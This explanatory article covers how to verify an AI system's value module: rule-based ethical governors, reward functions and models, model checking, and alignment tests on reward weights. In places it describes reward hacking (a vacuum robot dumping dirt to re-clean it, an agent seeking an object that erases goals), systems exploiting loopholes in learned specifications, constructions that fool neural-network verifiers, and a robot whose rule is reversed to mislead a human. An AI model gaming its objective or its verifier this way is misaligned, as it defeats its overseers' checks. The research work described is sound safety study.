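# Verifying that a small value module encodes the intended values

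## What a value module is and what verifying one means

A value module is the part of an AI system that encodes its objective by scoring or ranking outcomes, actions or answers. Other parts perceive, predict and plan. Not every AI system has a value module. In a single large neural network, any objective the system pursues is encoded among the same parameters that do everything else, so engineers can't simply extract it. Some designs keep the objective in one compact part that engineers can examine by itself.

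A value module can be a rule set, which lists what the system must and must not do. Roboticists have built rule sets called "ethical governors", which screen a robot's planned actions before it carries them out. A value module can also be a reward function, which gives each state, action or outcome a number for the system to maximise, or a reward model, a neural network that developers train on human preferences to score a language model's answers.

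The intended values are what the people responsible for the system want it to pursue, whether or not anyone has written them down. Verifying a value module means establishing that it encodes those values.

### Why check a part and not the whole

The hope rests mostly on the idea that objectives are simpler than the behaviour that serves them. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) illustrate this with an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky. A passenger whose friend is driving them to the airport through an unfamiliar city cannot predict a single turn, but can predict where the car will end up. The researchers expect the difference in complexity to widen, because agents may become much more complex as they grow more capable, while human objectives stay about as complex as they are now. They still expect human objectives to be too complicated to write down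 by hand.

A separate objective also makes it easier to tell whether a system misbehaves because its objective is wrong or because it pursues that objective badly. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, point out that people can measure a reward model's quality without trusting the agent that learns from it. They reproduce a comparison, across nine Atari games, between the reward a model learned from users' preferences and the game's true reward. The two agreed well in games such as Beamrider and Hero and poorly in games such as Breakout and Private Eye.

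Ordinary software offers a precedent. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, cite seL4, a complete operating-system kernel that its developers checked mathematically against a formal specification. They suggest that something similar could be possible for AI systems if designers build them from distinct components, including a utility function, so that guarantees about the components combine into guarantees about the whole, though they concede that the theory for combining them is incomplete. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) makes the more modest claim that engineers can prove things about core parts of a system under particular circumstances, and that such proofs provide some evidence about the rest.

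How much evidence depends on what exactly somebody has proved.

### Three claims

The statement "the module encodes the intended values" contains three separate claims.

1. *The module matches its specification.* A specification is a precise statement, in mathematics or logic, of what the module must compute. Any difference between what the module computes and what its specification says is an implementation gap.
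2. *The specification matches the intended values.* Any difference between them is a specification gap.
3. *The system feeds the module accurate inputs and acts on its output.* This is a matter of integration, that is, of how the module sits in the whole system.

One example is a thermostat whose value module ranks two actions, heating and not heating. Its specification is one sentence: "Rank heating first when the sensor reads below 19 °C, and rank not heating first otherwise." The sensor sends the temperature as one byte, in whole degrees from −128 to 127.

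Suppose the programmer treats that byte as a number from 0 to 255. A reading of −1 then becomes 255, and the module ranks not heating above heating during a frost. The specification matches what the owner wants, and the sensor and boiler work perfectly. The only fault is an implementation gap, and tests at 10, 18, 20 and 25 degrees would all miss it.

Now suppose the code is correct, but the owner spends half of each week elsewhere and wants the empty house kept just warm enough to protect the pipes. The specification doesn't include occupancy. Because of this specification gap, the module heats the empty house to 19 degrees even though it computes exactly what the specification requires.

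Finally, the integration can fail even when the code and the specification are both right. The installer might have mounted the sensor above a radiator, so that it reads 24 degrees in a room at 15. Or the sensor might be accurate but the switch to the boiler jammed, so that the module ranks heating first and nothing happens. Studying the module would not reveal either fault.

Russell and colleagues describe the same division using the form of a verification theorem about an agent, which is "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". An agent that satisfies the theorem can still do harm if φ is false in the real world, as with the sensor above the radiator, or if ψ is the wrong requirement. Their example of a wrong requirement is a robot vacuum cleaner given the task of cleaning up as much dirt as possible, when the requirement should have been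 a clean floor. If the robot can empty its own container, it will dump the dirt and clean it up again, over and over.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) includes in its glossary two questions that systems engineers use to distinguish verification from validation. The verification question is "did I build the system right?", and the validation question is "did I build the right system?" The glossary's definition of validation applies to the finished system as well as the specification, so it also covers integration.

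A proof can establish that the module matches its specification ψ, but not that ψ matches the intended values, because, as Russell and colleagues observe, nobody has a separate formal definition of "beneficial" or "desirable" to check ψ against. They add that even in ordinary software, writing a correct specification can be harder than writing correct code. Proposals for "guaranteed safe AI" face the same difficulty, since they would require a guarantee about an AI system relative to a written specification.

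One response is to learn the specification from people's feedback instead of writing it. Leike and colleagues consider this and accept that a formal proof is then only as useful as the learned specification is accurate. They also warn that if developers train a system to be easy to verify against a learned specification, the system may learn to exploit loopholes in it.

### Reward functions and policies

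Much of the work on value modules uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. The standard description of a task is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions.

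Michaud and colleagues use a simple task in which an agent moves about a grid, which it sees as a greyscale image of 11 by 11 pixels. Each episode starts with a goal block in either the top left or the bottom right corner, chosen at random. The state is the positions of the agent and the goal, the actions are steps, and the reward function gives 1 when the agent reaches and covers the goal and 0 otherwise. "Walk towards the goal" and "always walk to the top left" are both policies, but the second is worse because the goal is sometimes in the bottom right.

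A policy's regret is how much less true reward it collects on average than the best available policy. If V(π) is the average true reward that policy π collects, its regret is V(best) − V(π). Suppose an episode ends at the first corner the agent reaches, and both corners are equally likely to hold the goal. The best policy always walks to the goal and earns 1. A policy that always walks to the top left earns 0.5 on average, so its regret is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

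The researchers trained a neural network to reproduce the true reward function from the recorded moves of an expert player, and on this task its outputs closely matched the true rewards. They then measured how strongly each pixel influenced the output. The network depended almost entirely on the picture after a move and hardly at all on the picture before it, although the true rule requires the earlier picture, where the goal is still visible. They guessed that the network had learned a shortcut, which was to output 0 if a goal block is visible after the move and 1 if none is.

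Handmade inputs confirmed this. The network output about 1 when the goal was removed from the grid, though the correct output was 0. It output about 0 when a second goal was added, even though the agent had just reached the first one, and a negative number when the grid held many goals. Ordinary runs of the task would hardly have revealed this implementation gap, because the shortcut and the true rule agree whenever there is exactly one goal and it disappears only when the agent reaches it.

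How much the gap matters is less clear. Policies trained on the faulty learned reward did almost as well as policies trained on the true one, even in a new version of the task with two goals, because different reward functions can favour the same behaviour. But Michaud and colleagues also describe an object that would erase every goal block when the agent touched it. An agent maximising the learned reward would go straight to that object and receive a true reward of zero for doing so. A difference in scores can therefore be harmless in one environment and disastrous in another, so a verifier has to decide whether to check the scores or the behaviour they lead to.

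### What a proof covers

Formal verification is a mathematical proof, usually found or checked by a machine, that a program or model satisfies a specification. Even a trivial example shows its advantage over testing. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) considers a program that returns its input unchanged, f(x) = x, and a specification that the output must be at least 1 for every x within 0.1 of 1. Tests at 1, 1.05 and 1.1 would all pass, but the property is false because x = 0.99 is also a permitted input and gives 0.99.

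A weaker requirement is that the output be at least 0.9 whenever the input x is within 0.1 of 1. Every such x is at least 0.9, and the program returns x, so the output is at least 0.9. This is a complete proof for every real number from 0.9 to 1.1, because it relies only on a property they all share. Testing could not cover them all, because there are infinitely many and a test covers only the inputs that somebody runs.

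For neural networks the reasoning is longer but often similar. A verifier takes a whole range of inputs and computes bounds that are certain to enclose every possible output. These bounds can be too loose. For example, g(x) = x − x is always 0, so it never exceeds 0.1 for x in the same range. But interval arithmetic, which tracks only the smallest and largest value of each quantity, treats the two occurrences of x as if they could vary independently. It gives a range from 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2 to 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2, which is too wide to prove this. Splitting the inputs at 1 gives a range from −0.1 to 0.1 for each half, which is enough. Verifiers that use "branch and bound" divide a hard problem into easier ones in this way.

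Two properties describe how far anyone can rely on a verifier:

- A sound verifier never declares a false property proved.
- A complete verifier, given enough time, either proves the property or finds a counterexample.

Interval arithmetic without splitting is sound but not complete. *FAME* (2026) calls the result a "don't know" state, in which the property is true but the verifier cannot prove it. Definitions of completeness vary slightly between papers. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) treats termination as a separate property, whereas *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) includes a finite running time in completeness. For anyone who relies on a value module, unsoundness is a more serious defect than incompleteness, which wastes time and leaves questions open. Soundness alone is not enough, though, because a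 verifier that always answered "unknown" would be sound but useless.

A sound verifier's proof also applies only to a mathematical description of the network, which differs slightly from what the computer runs because real chips round the results of arithmetic. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) exploits the difference between the full-precision network and the deployed one, with constructions that mislead every sound verifier its authors knew of.

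Model checking is a form of formal verification that suits systems with distinct states. It automatically explores every reachable state of a program or model to see whether a logical property always holds. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot in an office building that must keep returning to two offices forever, never enter the conference room while people are using it, and visit the break room at least once. The robot can run forever, but if there are finitely many states it must eventually revisit some of them, so the checker can follow every possible step and still finish. The checker then either confirms the property or produces a sequence of steps that breaks it.

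Manganaris and colleagues contrast this with falsification, in which a program searches for an input that breaks the property. Falsification is good at finding bugs, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the property holds. But model checking requires a description of the system in discrete states, and they consider it unrealistic in most cases to assume that such a description represents a robot's environment faithfully. This is less of a problem for a rule set, whose conditions are usually discrete already.

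### When testing can cover everything

Exhaustive testing means running the module on every input in a finite set. The result is as strong as a proof for that set, and the tester doesn't need to understand how the module works. The thermostat accepts only 256 readings, so a loop of a few lines would have caught the frost bug.

The method's feasibility depends on the number of possible inputs. A function of one 32-bit number has 2^32 possible inputs, about 4.3 billion. A computer that evaluates the function a billion times per second would test them all in a little over four seconds. A function of two such numbers has 2^64 possible pairs of inputs, about 1.8 × 10^19, and the same computer would need roughly 585 years. Each additional 32-bit number multiplies the total by about 4.3 billion.

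Gladman, Innocente and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Single, Double, Double Extended, and Quadruple Precision*, reached this boundary when they measured the errors in the standard software libraries that compute sines, logarithms and powers. For functions of one 32-bit number, they tried every value, so the largest error they report is the true maximum. For functions of two such numbers, they write that a full search is not possible "with academic resources", so they sampled. They started with about a million random inputs in each half of the range, kept the regions with the largest errors, divided those again and repeated the process. The largest error they found is only a lower bound on the true maximum, because an untried pair may give a larger one.

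Even testing every input verifies a function only under the conditions of the test. AMD's 32-bit hyperbolic tangent gives the correctly rounded answer for every input when the processor rounds to the nearest number. When the processor rounds towards zero, Gladman and colleagues found an input near 9.01 for which the function returns 1 instead of the largest 32-bit number below 1. They also note that the same library can give different results on different hardware.

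They could count errors only because they had the right answers, which they computed with a second library at higher precision. An exhaustive test of a value module also needs the right answer for every input. The thermostat's specification gives one for each of its 256 readings, but reward models have no specification. A researcher can record a reward model's score for every answer in a finite set, and so know exactly what the model computes on that set, but has no list of correct scores to compare those scores with.

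## A robot's ethical decision module checked in every possible case

*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) traces ethical governors to Ronald Arkin's group at Georgia Tech, which designed one for autonomous weapons. The governor was a separate module that intercepted any command involving lethal force, checked it against a list of prohibitions and obligations, and vetoed the command if it broke any of them. The group assumed that the weapon could identify its targets accurately, and acknowledged that this was a major assumption.

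Alan Winfield and colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory built a governor, called a consequence engine, that also predicts what will happen to people nearby. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt it so that a model checker could explore it. The module is small enough for the checker to go through every case in an abstract version of its task.

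### How the consequence engine chooses

*On internal models part 2 ethical robot* (Winfield, 2014) describes a robot near a hole that a human is walking towards. The robot can safely stand still or turn left. If it goes straight ahead it will fall in, and if it turns right it will probably collide with the human. A robot programmed only to protect itself would never turn right. But turning right is the best choice, because the collision could stop the human from falling.

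To work this out, the robot carries a simulator of itself and its surroundings. It can typically simulate 30 possible actions every half second, according to Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*. In the version that Dennis and colleagues verified, the choice then takes four steps:

1. For each available action, the simulator returns a list of outcomes. Each outcome pairs a type of actor with an event, such as "human, hole" or "robot, collision".
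2. The module gives each outcome a severity score. The example scores are 0 for safety, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall into the hole.
3. The module adds up the scores for humans under each action and keeps only the actions with the lowest total.
4. Among those, it adds up the scores for the robot and again keeps the actions with the lowest total.

If several actions remain, the robot's ordinary controller picks the one that brings it closest to its goal.

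Let S(t, a) be the total severity of action a for actors of type t, and let keep(t, A) be the set of actions in A with the lowest S(t, a). The module computes keep(robot, keep(human, A)). Because it compares human totals first, a lower robot total cannot make up for a higher human total.

For Winfield's scenario the totals are as follows.

| Action | Predicted outcomes | Human total | Robot total |
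|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | Human falls | 10 | 0 |
| Turn left | Human falls | 10 | 0 |
| Go straight ahead | Human and robot both fall | 10 | 10 |
| Turn right | Human and robot collide | 4 | 4 |

The lowest human total is 4, so step 3 keeps only "turn right" and the robot blocks the human's way. If the human were standing still, the human totals would be 0, 0, 0 and 4. Step 3 would remove "turn right", step 4 would remove "go straight ahead", and the ordinary controller would choose between the two safe actions.

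### The grid and the physical robots

Dennis and colleagues used AJPF, a model checker for agent programs written in Java. It runs the program itself along every possible path, so there is no need for a separate model of the program that might not match it. The drawback is that everything, including the simulated world around the robot, has to be Java code with finitely many states.

They therefore replaced the laboratory floor with a grid of 5 by 5 squares. The hole is in the centre, and the robot and two humans start in a column along one side. At each time step the robot can move to any square, and each human has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

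The checker confirmed that the robot always reaches its goal. It also confirmed that if the robot registers that a given human is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, that human does not fall. The researchers could not prove that the humans never fall, because a human can fall when the hole lies between them and the robot. In that case, the robot cannot reach them in a straight line without falling in first.

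Dennis and colleagues had not necessarily expected the rescue property to hold for both humans, since a robot that can reach only one of them must leave the other at risk. It held by accident, because of the set-up. The robot cannot tell that the humans are in danger until they have moved, and its own first move always takes it to the same far corner. Whenever both humans walked towards the hole at once, the hole was between the robot and human 2. The robot then had no safe path to human 2, so the property required nothing of it. The researchers note that the result would have been different if the robot had picked at random among equally good squares.

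They also exported the program to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities, and report that human 1 never falls and that human 2 falls with a probability of 0.71875. The second figure is probably the probability that human 2 *never* falls. In the development log of the research project behind the paper, Verifiable Autonomy's *Developing an Ethical Consequence Engine* (2014), 0.71875 is the result of a query for that probability. If the paper took its figure from that query, the probability of a fall is 1 − 0.71875 = 0.28125. The theorems do not depend on this number, but the slip shows that a checker's guarantee covers only the formula it checked, not later descriptions of it.

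Winfield's physical experiments used small, simple robots called e-pucks, with other e-pucks standing in for the humans. With one "human", the robot diverted it from the hole every time. With two, it rescued at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference between these results and their grid results mainly to the grid's crudeness, because a robot that can cross the whole arena in one step never runs out of time.

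Winfield also attributes the failures to the e-puck reconsidering its decision every half second. With two humans in danger, it often dithered between them. In one run it could easily have reached the second human, but both fell in. Each choice may have followed the rule, because the rule compares single actions and doesn't require the robot to finish what it starts.

The e-pucks also did not run the code that the checker explored. Their Python program scored each action with a weighted sum of several quantities, including its distance from the goal and the danger to each actor, and picked the action with the highest score. Dennis and colleagues replaced this sum with the two-stage filter described above, which is closer to Winfield's original description. They argue that suitable weights make the sum behave like the filter, and that Winfield's team had chosen such weights, but they do not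 prove that the two programs agree.

### All 65,536 cases

Results on the grid depend not only on the module but also on where the hole is and how the humans move, so Dennis and colleagues removed the grid and tested the module alone. They gave it four abstract actions. For each action, the test environment could return any combination of four outcomes: human in the hole, robot in the hole, human in a collision, and robot in a collision. Each action therefore had 2^4 = 16 possible sets of outcomes, and AJPF explored all 16^4 = 65,536 combinations across the four actions.

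The researchers also made the module record its predictions and its selected actions as "beliefs", which are stored statements that the checker can read. They then proved two main properties:

- *No avoidable human fall.* If the module selects an action and predicts that it will put the human in the hole, it predicts the same for every other action.
- *No needless robot fall.* If the module selects an action and predicts that it will put the robot in the hole, then it predicts that every other action will put the human in the hole, put the robot in the hole or involve the human in a collision.

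They could prove similar properties for the other outcomes.

A simple argument by hand shows why there is no avoidable human fall. In this environment the human total can only be 0, 4, 10 or 14. Any action with a fall scores at least 10 and any action without one scores at most 4, so an action with a fall can never have the lowest total when an action without one is available. The machine check adds assurance that the program implements this argument without sorting or bookkeeping errors.

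Verifiable Autonomy reports that checking one property took almost two hours. A plain loop over 65,536 cases would finish in well under a second, but AJPF runs the module inside an interpreter, which runs on a modified Java virtual machine.

Dennis and colleagues conclude that the module captures the order of priorities they intended. This is a stronger result than most value modules have. But it concerns predicted outcomes, so it holds even if the simulator predicts wrongly. The Verifiable Autonomy project announced the paper in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2014), calling the work "only preliminary" and the scenario "very abstract".

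### Three collisions count as worse than one fall

The module adds up the scores for every human an action affects. Suppose a robot is near three people. If it swerves, it will collide with all three, and the human total is 3 × 4 = 12. If it stays where it is, one person will fall into the hole, and the total is 10. The module keeps the action with the lower total, so the robot stays where it is and the person falls.

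Few people would want the module to let one person fall into a hole to save three others from a "collision", especially because the three would only have to step aside. Winfield explains that the score of 4 stands for ordinary obstacle avoidance, with no contact.

In this case the property of no avoidable human fall is false, although the checker proved it. The proof covers an environment where an action can include the outcome "human, collision" at most once, so a human total of 12 never occurs. It can't occur on the grid either, because there are only two humans and two collisions total 8.

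More generally, suppose a fall scores F and a collision scores C, where higher is worse, and each of n people can be in at most one collision. An action that avoids every fall can then score as high as nC, while an action that allows a fall can score as low as F. The module is therefore certain to avoid an avoidable fall only if F > nC. With scores of 10 and 4, this is true for one or two people but not for three. Raising the fall score to 13 would make it true for three people but not for four. In the isolated check n is in effect 1, so scores of 5 and 4 would also have passed. The check establishes that a fall is worse than a collision but not by how much, and the size of the difference matters once the module adds scores together.

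According to the log, the first version of the module judged an action by its worst outcome for any human. Letting one person fall scored the same as letting two fall, 10, so the module gave no preference to saving one person when the robot could not save both. To fix this, Louise Dennis changed the rule on 1 October 2014 to a sum over all the humans. When she ran PRISM again, the probability that human 1 falls had dropped from 0.125 to 0. The old rule would have handled the three collisions correctly, because their worst outcome scores only 4. The change therefore introduced a new unintended value, which neither test environment could reveal.

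A larger check would have found it, but somebody would first have had to realise that the number of people matters. If each human outcome can occur from zero to three times, an action has 4 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 64 possible sets of outcomes, and four actions have 64^4, or about 16.8 million, which is 256 times as many cases as before. If the running time grew in proportion, two hours would become about three weeks, although a plain loop could still cover all the cases quickly.

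### What the rule cannot express

Dennis and colleagues acknowledge other limits of their rule. Because the rule always puts humans first, it cannot allow trivial harm to a human to prevent a disaster for the robot. Their example is a robot that could avoid its own destruction by moving "too close" to a person. If moving too close has any severity score above 0, the module selects the robot's destruction.

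The rule also ignores context, so it treats an outcome as equally bad in all circumstances. The researchers expect this to be too simple for robots in the home, where a duty to report a problem may compete with a person's privacy. Because the simulator looks only one action ahead, the module cannot detect when a harmless action will leave the robot with only harmful options. The module also depends on the simulator itself, and on someone having already chosen the right priorities.

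Dennis, Fisher and colleagues built another system, ETHAN, which chooses between emergency plans for unmanned aircraft. Its ethical policy ranks plans by the principles they violate, and the ranking can depend on the context. Dennis and Fisher report using model checking to confirm that ETHAN selects a plan that violates a principle only when every other available plan is worse. However, ETHAN receives its plans already labelled with the principles they violate, so the proof assumes the labels are correct.

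*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* describes a more general trade-off. Engineers can verify a rule-based system before use because its ethical theory is fixed in advance, but they can only implement a general guideline in a reduced form, with one clear interpretation. In the consequence engine, "do not let a human come to harm" became "avoid two kinds of event, with these scores". This reduction made the check possible, but it was also the source of the error in the three collisions.

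### How small a change reverses the module

A compact value module is also easy to alter. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) demonstrated this in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* with two humanoid Nao robots. One played a human who had to walk to one of two positions and was rewarded for choosing the right one and penalized for choosing the wrong one. The other was an assistant that had the right answer. The assistant could go to either position, point to either position or do nothing. About once a second, it predicted where both robots would end up under each of these five actions.

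The module then calculated how desirable each predicted ending was for the human and for the assistant. The formula was q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25))), where d is the final distance in metres from the wrong position. Someone who ends up at the wrong position gets about 0.08, and someone who ends up a metre away gets more than 0.99. One further line of code combined the two values into the score that the assistant maximised, and the researchers tried three versions of that line:

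- With the human's value, the assistant pointed to the right position whenever the human was heading for the wrong one, and otherwise did nothing.
- With its own value, it went to the right position itself and ignored the human, sometimes blocking the way.
- With *minus* the human's value, it pointed to the wrong position whenever the human was heading for the right one.

Everything else in the program stayed the same. To either help or harm someone, the assistant must predict what that person will do and what would be good for them.

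In his contribution to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), Winfield calls the few lines that hold a robot's ethical rules "a single point of vulnerability". Verification offers some protection. If somebody changed Dennis and colleagues' module to keep the actions with the *highest* human total, an engineer who reran the check would find that the module no longer prevented every avoidable human fall. But the proof applies only to the program the checker explored, and it can't stop anyone from installing a different one.

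In the conference version of *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) consider having the manufacturer encrypt the rules, or having the robot confirm them with a secure server and switch off its ethical behaviour if the confirmation fails. They doubt this would deter determined hackers, who might steal the keys. They accept that hackers can also attack robots without explicit ethics, but argue that turning such a robot into a weapon takes far more work. They conclude that the risk raises "serious doubts" about building ethical decision-making into safety-critical machines such as driverless cars.

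Their experiments show that the reversal is easy for someone who can already edit the code, a result they call hardly surprising. The experiments do not show how easily an outsider could gain that access. The question has had little practical urgency so far because, as Winfield said in June 2025, no ethical robots were in real-world use.

### A governor with a learned part

Some newer governors learn part of their judgement from examples, which doesn't always make them harder to inspect. Dennis and Fisher describe GenEth, a system that learned from professional ethicists' decisions how to weigh features such as privacy and patient safety. It learned a set of inequalities that a person can read and that GenEth can cite when explaining a choice.

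A neural network is harder to inspect. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, built a governor for a simulated robot arm around DistilBERT, a small language model. They trained it on ETHICS, a dataset of short descriptions of actions that people have labelled as morally acceptable or unacceptable. The governor reads a description of the arm's next task and calculates a risk score:

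R = 0.6 × (probability that the task is unsafe) + 0.2 × (uncertainty) + 0.2 × (variance)

The uncertainty is 1 minus the larger of the network's two probabilities, and the variance measures how far apart those probabilities are. If R is below a threshold, the arm carries out the task. Otherwise, it moves to a safe position.

An engineer could verify this last rule in minutes. In the formula, the variance term is greatest when the network is certain, which is when the uncertainty term is lowest. The two terms therefore partly cancel out, which is odd for a score meant to respond to uncertainty.

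But the unsafe probability comes from the network, and nobody has a specification for that. The researchers had only labelled examples. The network correctly classified about 73% of 2,782 descriptions held out of training. It accepted 419 of the 1,285 unacceptable actions, about a third. During training, its error on its training examples fell almost to zero while its error on the others roughly tripled, a sign that it was memorising them.

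The network wrongly accepted 33% of the unacceptable actions and wrongly rejected 22% of the acceptable ones. The researchers describe the governor as a conservative safety filter, but such a filter would err on the side of blocking. Lowering the threshold would make the governor block more tasks of both kinds, but it would not show which descriptions the network gets wrong.

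## A short test for whether two reward functions agree

Dennis and colleagues chose the consequence engine's severity scores themselves. An engineer may instead want to know whether a robot that somebody else trained, with its own reward function, will behave acceptably. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) proposes a test made up of a short, fixed list of questions. A person can put these questions to any robot, and ideally only robots with acceptable values pass.

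The test treats the human's own reward function, R, as correct. In the simplest setting, the human can write R down, so R is the specification, and the researchers assume that it has no specification gap. This is a strong assumption even for a narrow task. *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024) recounts that Knox and colleagues found major flaws in existing human-designed reward functions for autonomous driving. The test can't detect flaws in R because it only compares the robot's reward function, R′, with R.

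### What counts as aligned

Brown and colleagues add up rewards over time with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. A reward t steps in the future counts γ^t times as much as the same reward now. Let V(π, s) be the total that a robot can expect under the *human's* reward function if it starts in state s and follows policy π, and let V*(s) be the highest total any policy can achieve from there. The robot's policy π′ is ε-value aligned if

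V*(s) − V(π′, s) ≤ ε for every state s.

Exact alignment means ε = 0. The left-hand side is the robot's regret when it starts in s. Limiting regret in every state is stricter than limiting the average, because a robot with low average regret can still do terribly in a rare state.

This definition concerns behaviour, so R′ need not equal R. Doubling every reward, for example, changes no decision. A less obvious change is potential shaping, which gives each state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by taking action a:

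R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) briefly derives why this is harmless. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to the total, and the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The two terms in Φ(s₁) cancel, and the same happens at every later state. If the potentials are bounded and the task goes on forever, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The robot cannot choose its starting state, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount.

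For example, let γ = 0.9 and let every state have a potential of −10. Each step then earns an extra 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1. Over an endless task, every policy collects exactly 10 extra in discounted reward, so the bonus gives no incentive to keep moving. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise explains that no policy can raise its total by looping, even though every step around a loop can earn a bonus. It also restates the converse, which Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999. Without further assumptions about the environment, potential shaping is the only change of this type certain to preserve the best policies, apart from rescaling the rewards and adding a constant.

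In a single known environment, two reward functions can differ far more and still make the same actions best. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show exactly how much in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Each state s can have any number Ψ(s), provided that for every best action, the expected reward plus γ times the expected Ψ of the next state equals Ψ(s). For every worse action, this sum must be less than Ψ(s), but it can be less by any amount. A human might therefore consider a mistake disastrous and a robot might consider it trivial, and both would still avoid it.

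Comparing R and R′ number by number would therefore reject many robots that behave perfectly. Brown and colleagues instead compare the decisions the two functions lead to.

### One inequality for each possible mistake

The researchers assume that the robot is rational, meaning it takes only actions that are best under its own reward function. They also assume that the human and the robot describe each state by the same list of k features, such as the colour of a grid cell, and that each computes rewards as a weighted sum of those features. The human's weights are w and the robot's are w′.

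A rational robot is exactly aligned if every policy that is optimal under R′ is also optimal under R. Sharing one optimal policy is not enough, because every policy is optimal for a robot whose reward weights are all zero, including the human's favourite and the most destructive one.

The test takes three steps to construct:

1. Compute a best policy π* for the human's reward function.
2. For each state s and action a, compute μ(s, a), the expected discounted total of each feature if the robot takes a and then follows π*.
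3. For each best action a and each worse action b in the same state, write down the inequality w′ · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) > 0.

The product w′ · μ(s, a) is the value the robot assigns to taking action a in state s and then following π*. Each inequality therefore requires the robot to agree with the human that a is better than b.

Brown and colleagues call the set of weights that satisfy every inequality the *aligned reward polytope*. Each inequality cuts the space of possible weights in half along a flat boundary through zero, and the polytope is the region left after all the cuts. It has no outer limit because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change whether they satisfy the inequalities. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) uses similar geometry to learn weights from people's preferences, and for the same reason it keeps only the direction of the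 weight vector.

Suppose that a robot's weights satisfy every inequality. If the robot were following π*, any single departure from it would strictly reduce the robot's own total. By the policy improvement theorem, no combination of departures would increase that total either, so π* is also optimal for the robot. Because each departure causes a strict loss, the robot has no reason to choose an action that the human considers worse.

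Satisfying the inequalities is sufficient for alignment but not necessary. Suppose the human is equally happy for the robot to go to room A or room B, and doesn't want it in room C. A robot that assigns 1 to A, 0 to C and −1 to B will always go to A, which the human is happy with. But it fails the test because one inequality requires it to prefer B to C.

Ties like this also reveal a gap in the published proof, which doesn't account for the possibility that the robot might prefer one option where the human has no preference. Suppose a robot can go directly to room A, which the human values at 1, or enter a corridor that leads to rooms B and C, which the human values at 0. The human doesn't mind which way the robot turns in the corridor, so no inequality compares B with C. If π* turns towards B, and the robot's weights are 1 for A, 0 for B and 2 for C, the only inequality compares A with B.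 The robot passes, but then goes to C instead of A. It would still pass if π* tossed a coin in the corridor, because with a discount factor of 0.9 the robot would value the corridor at 0.81 and room A at 0.9.

The guarantee holds if the human has exactly one best action in every state, or if tied actions have identical feature totals, as equally good routes across a grid often do.

### Two questions about an island

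Brown and colleagues give the example of a grid that represents an island. The human's reward is +50 for the green goal, −1 for each step on white land and −50 for each step in blue water. Their method reduced the test to two questions, and in each the robot chooses between two paths. The first checks whether the robot prefers reaching the goal to visiting more white cells, and the second checks whether it prefers crossing white cells to crossing blue ones.

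The arithmetic is easier to follow on a smaller island with six cells:

| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| White (start) | Blue | Green |
| White | White | White |

The robot moves up, down, left or right, and stays where it is if it tries to leave the grid. The task ends at the green cell, and the discount factor is 0.9. From the start, the short cut through the water is worth 0.9² × 50 − 1 − 0.9 × 50 = −5.5 to the human. The detour along the bottom row is worth 0.9⁴ × 50 − (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³) ≈ 29.4, so the human prefers the detour.

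Each of the five cells outside the goal has one best action and three worse ones, which gives 15 inequalities. If g, w and b are the robot's weights for green, white and blue, all 15 follow from just two:

- *Finishing beats wandering:* g > 10w. A robot that stays on white land forever collects w + 0.9w + 0.81w + …, which adds up to 10w.
- *The detour beats the short cut:* b < 2.71w − 0.171g.

The tester can put each of these to the robot as a choice between two paths. Six sets of weights give these results:

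| Green, white, blue | Finishing beats wandering | Detour beats short cut | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, −1, −50 (the human's) | Yes | Yes | Takes the detour |
| 100, −2, −100 | Yes | Yes | Takes the detour |
| 50, 1, −50 | Yes | Yes | Takes the detour |
| 50, 6, −50 | No | Yes | Stays on white land forever |
| 50, −1, −5 | Yes | No | Wades through the water |
| 0, 0, 0 | No | No | Anything |

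The robot with a weight of +1 for white land is rewarded for walking, while the human wants it to hurry. It still passes because endless walking is worth only 10 and the goal is worth 50. The robot with a weight of −5 for water ranks the three colours in the right order but fails because the penalty is too small to justify the detour, which would require a weight below about −11.3.

### How many questions the tester needs

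The number of questions depends on what the tester can ask. Brown and colleagues consider four types of query:

- *Weights.* One query is enough, because the tester can put the weights straight into the inequalities.
- *Rewards of individual states.* At most k queries are needed. Each answer gives one linear equation, and the tester solves the equations for the weights.
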